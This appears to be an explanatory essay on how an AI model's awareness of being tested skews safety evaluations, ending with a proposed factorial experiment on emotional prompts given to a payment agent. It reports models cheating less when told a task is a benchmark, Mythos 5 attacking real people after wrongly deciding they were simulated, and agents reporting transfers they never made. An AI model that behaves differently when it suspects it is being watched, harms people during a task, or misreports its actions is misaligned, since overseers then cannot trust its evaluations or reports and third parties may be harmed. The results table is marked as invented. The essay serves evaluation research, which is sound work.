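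It is harder to establish how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports only modest effects so far. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes that model's system card on an earlier experiment that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. This modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts. If the same applies to newer models, a malicious persona could have a larger effect in real use than in a test.

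One sentence about testing had a much larger effect in a small experiment from November. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting way to cheat and added a line at the top that called the environment "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The line didn't change the task, but Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative, but the experiment is easy to repeat with other tasks.

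In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's recognition that it was being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the system card for not estimating how much, or in which direction, behavior changed. The criticism is fair, because a reader can't correct a score without knowing the direction of its error.

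The error doesn't always make the model look better than it is. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

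XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognized the test. The same uncertainty affects any comparison between a neutral prompt and an emotional one. A paragraph about desperation might look staged and make the model suspect a test, which could hide an effect that the emotion would have in real use.

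### A design that separates the causes

A factorial design tests every combination of several factors, so it can show both what each factor does and whether one changes the effect of another. For the payment agent, the main factor would be the text added to the neutral prompt:

| Added text | Content |
|---|---|
| None | The neutral prompt alone |
| Irrelevant | A paragraph about the office's new carpet |
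| Emotion only | A paragraph of the same length about feeling desperate, with no cause and no advice |
| Emotion and instruction | The same feeling at the same length, plus "do whatever it takes" |

The emotional paragraph gives no cause for the emotion, because a cause such as imminent bankruptcy would also change the facts of the decision. A second factor would be how strict the rule is, either an instruction that the agent should avoid using the deposits or a hard constraint against using them under any circumstances. A third would be need, meaning whether the ordinary account holds enough money.

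That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. Each condition uses the same ten versions of the task, which differ in their bills and in the wording of the added text. Running each version 20 times per condition takes 3,200 runs in total, about as many as there were sessions in Anthropic's audit of a single model. The error bars should come from the variation between the ten versions, because treating all 200 runs in a condition as independent would repeat the mistake in the variance example.

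Here are some invented results for the conditions with too little money.

| Added text | Soft rule | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% |
| Irrelevant | 24% | 1% |
| Emotion only | 39% | 1% |
| Emotion and instruction | 60% | 12% |

Under the soft rule, the emotion adds 15 percentage points, raising the rate from 24% to 39%. Comparing it with the neutral prompt alone would give 19 points and wrongly attribute the effect of extra text to the emotion. The agent keeps to the hard constraint when prompted with the emotion, but not when given the instruction. A developer with these results should be more concerned about who can instruct the agent than about prompted emotions.

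If the emotion-only figure under the hard constraint were also 12%, the emotion alone would be enough to weaken the constraint, and telling the agent to ignore conflicting orders would probably not fix the problem. A test with only a neutral prompt would give 1% in both cases.

The evaluator should count transfers in the account's log, since agents sometimes report actions they never took. Repeating some conditions with peralice's line about a benchmark would also help. If the emotional paragraph raised the theft rate only when that line was absent, the model's compliance with the rule would depend on being told about the test.
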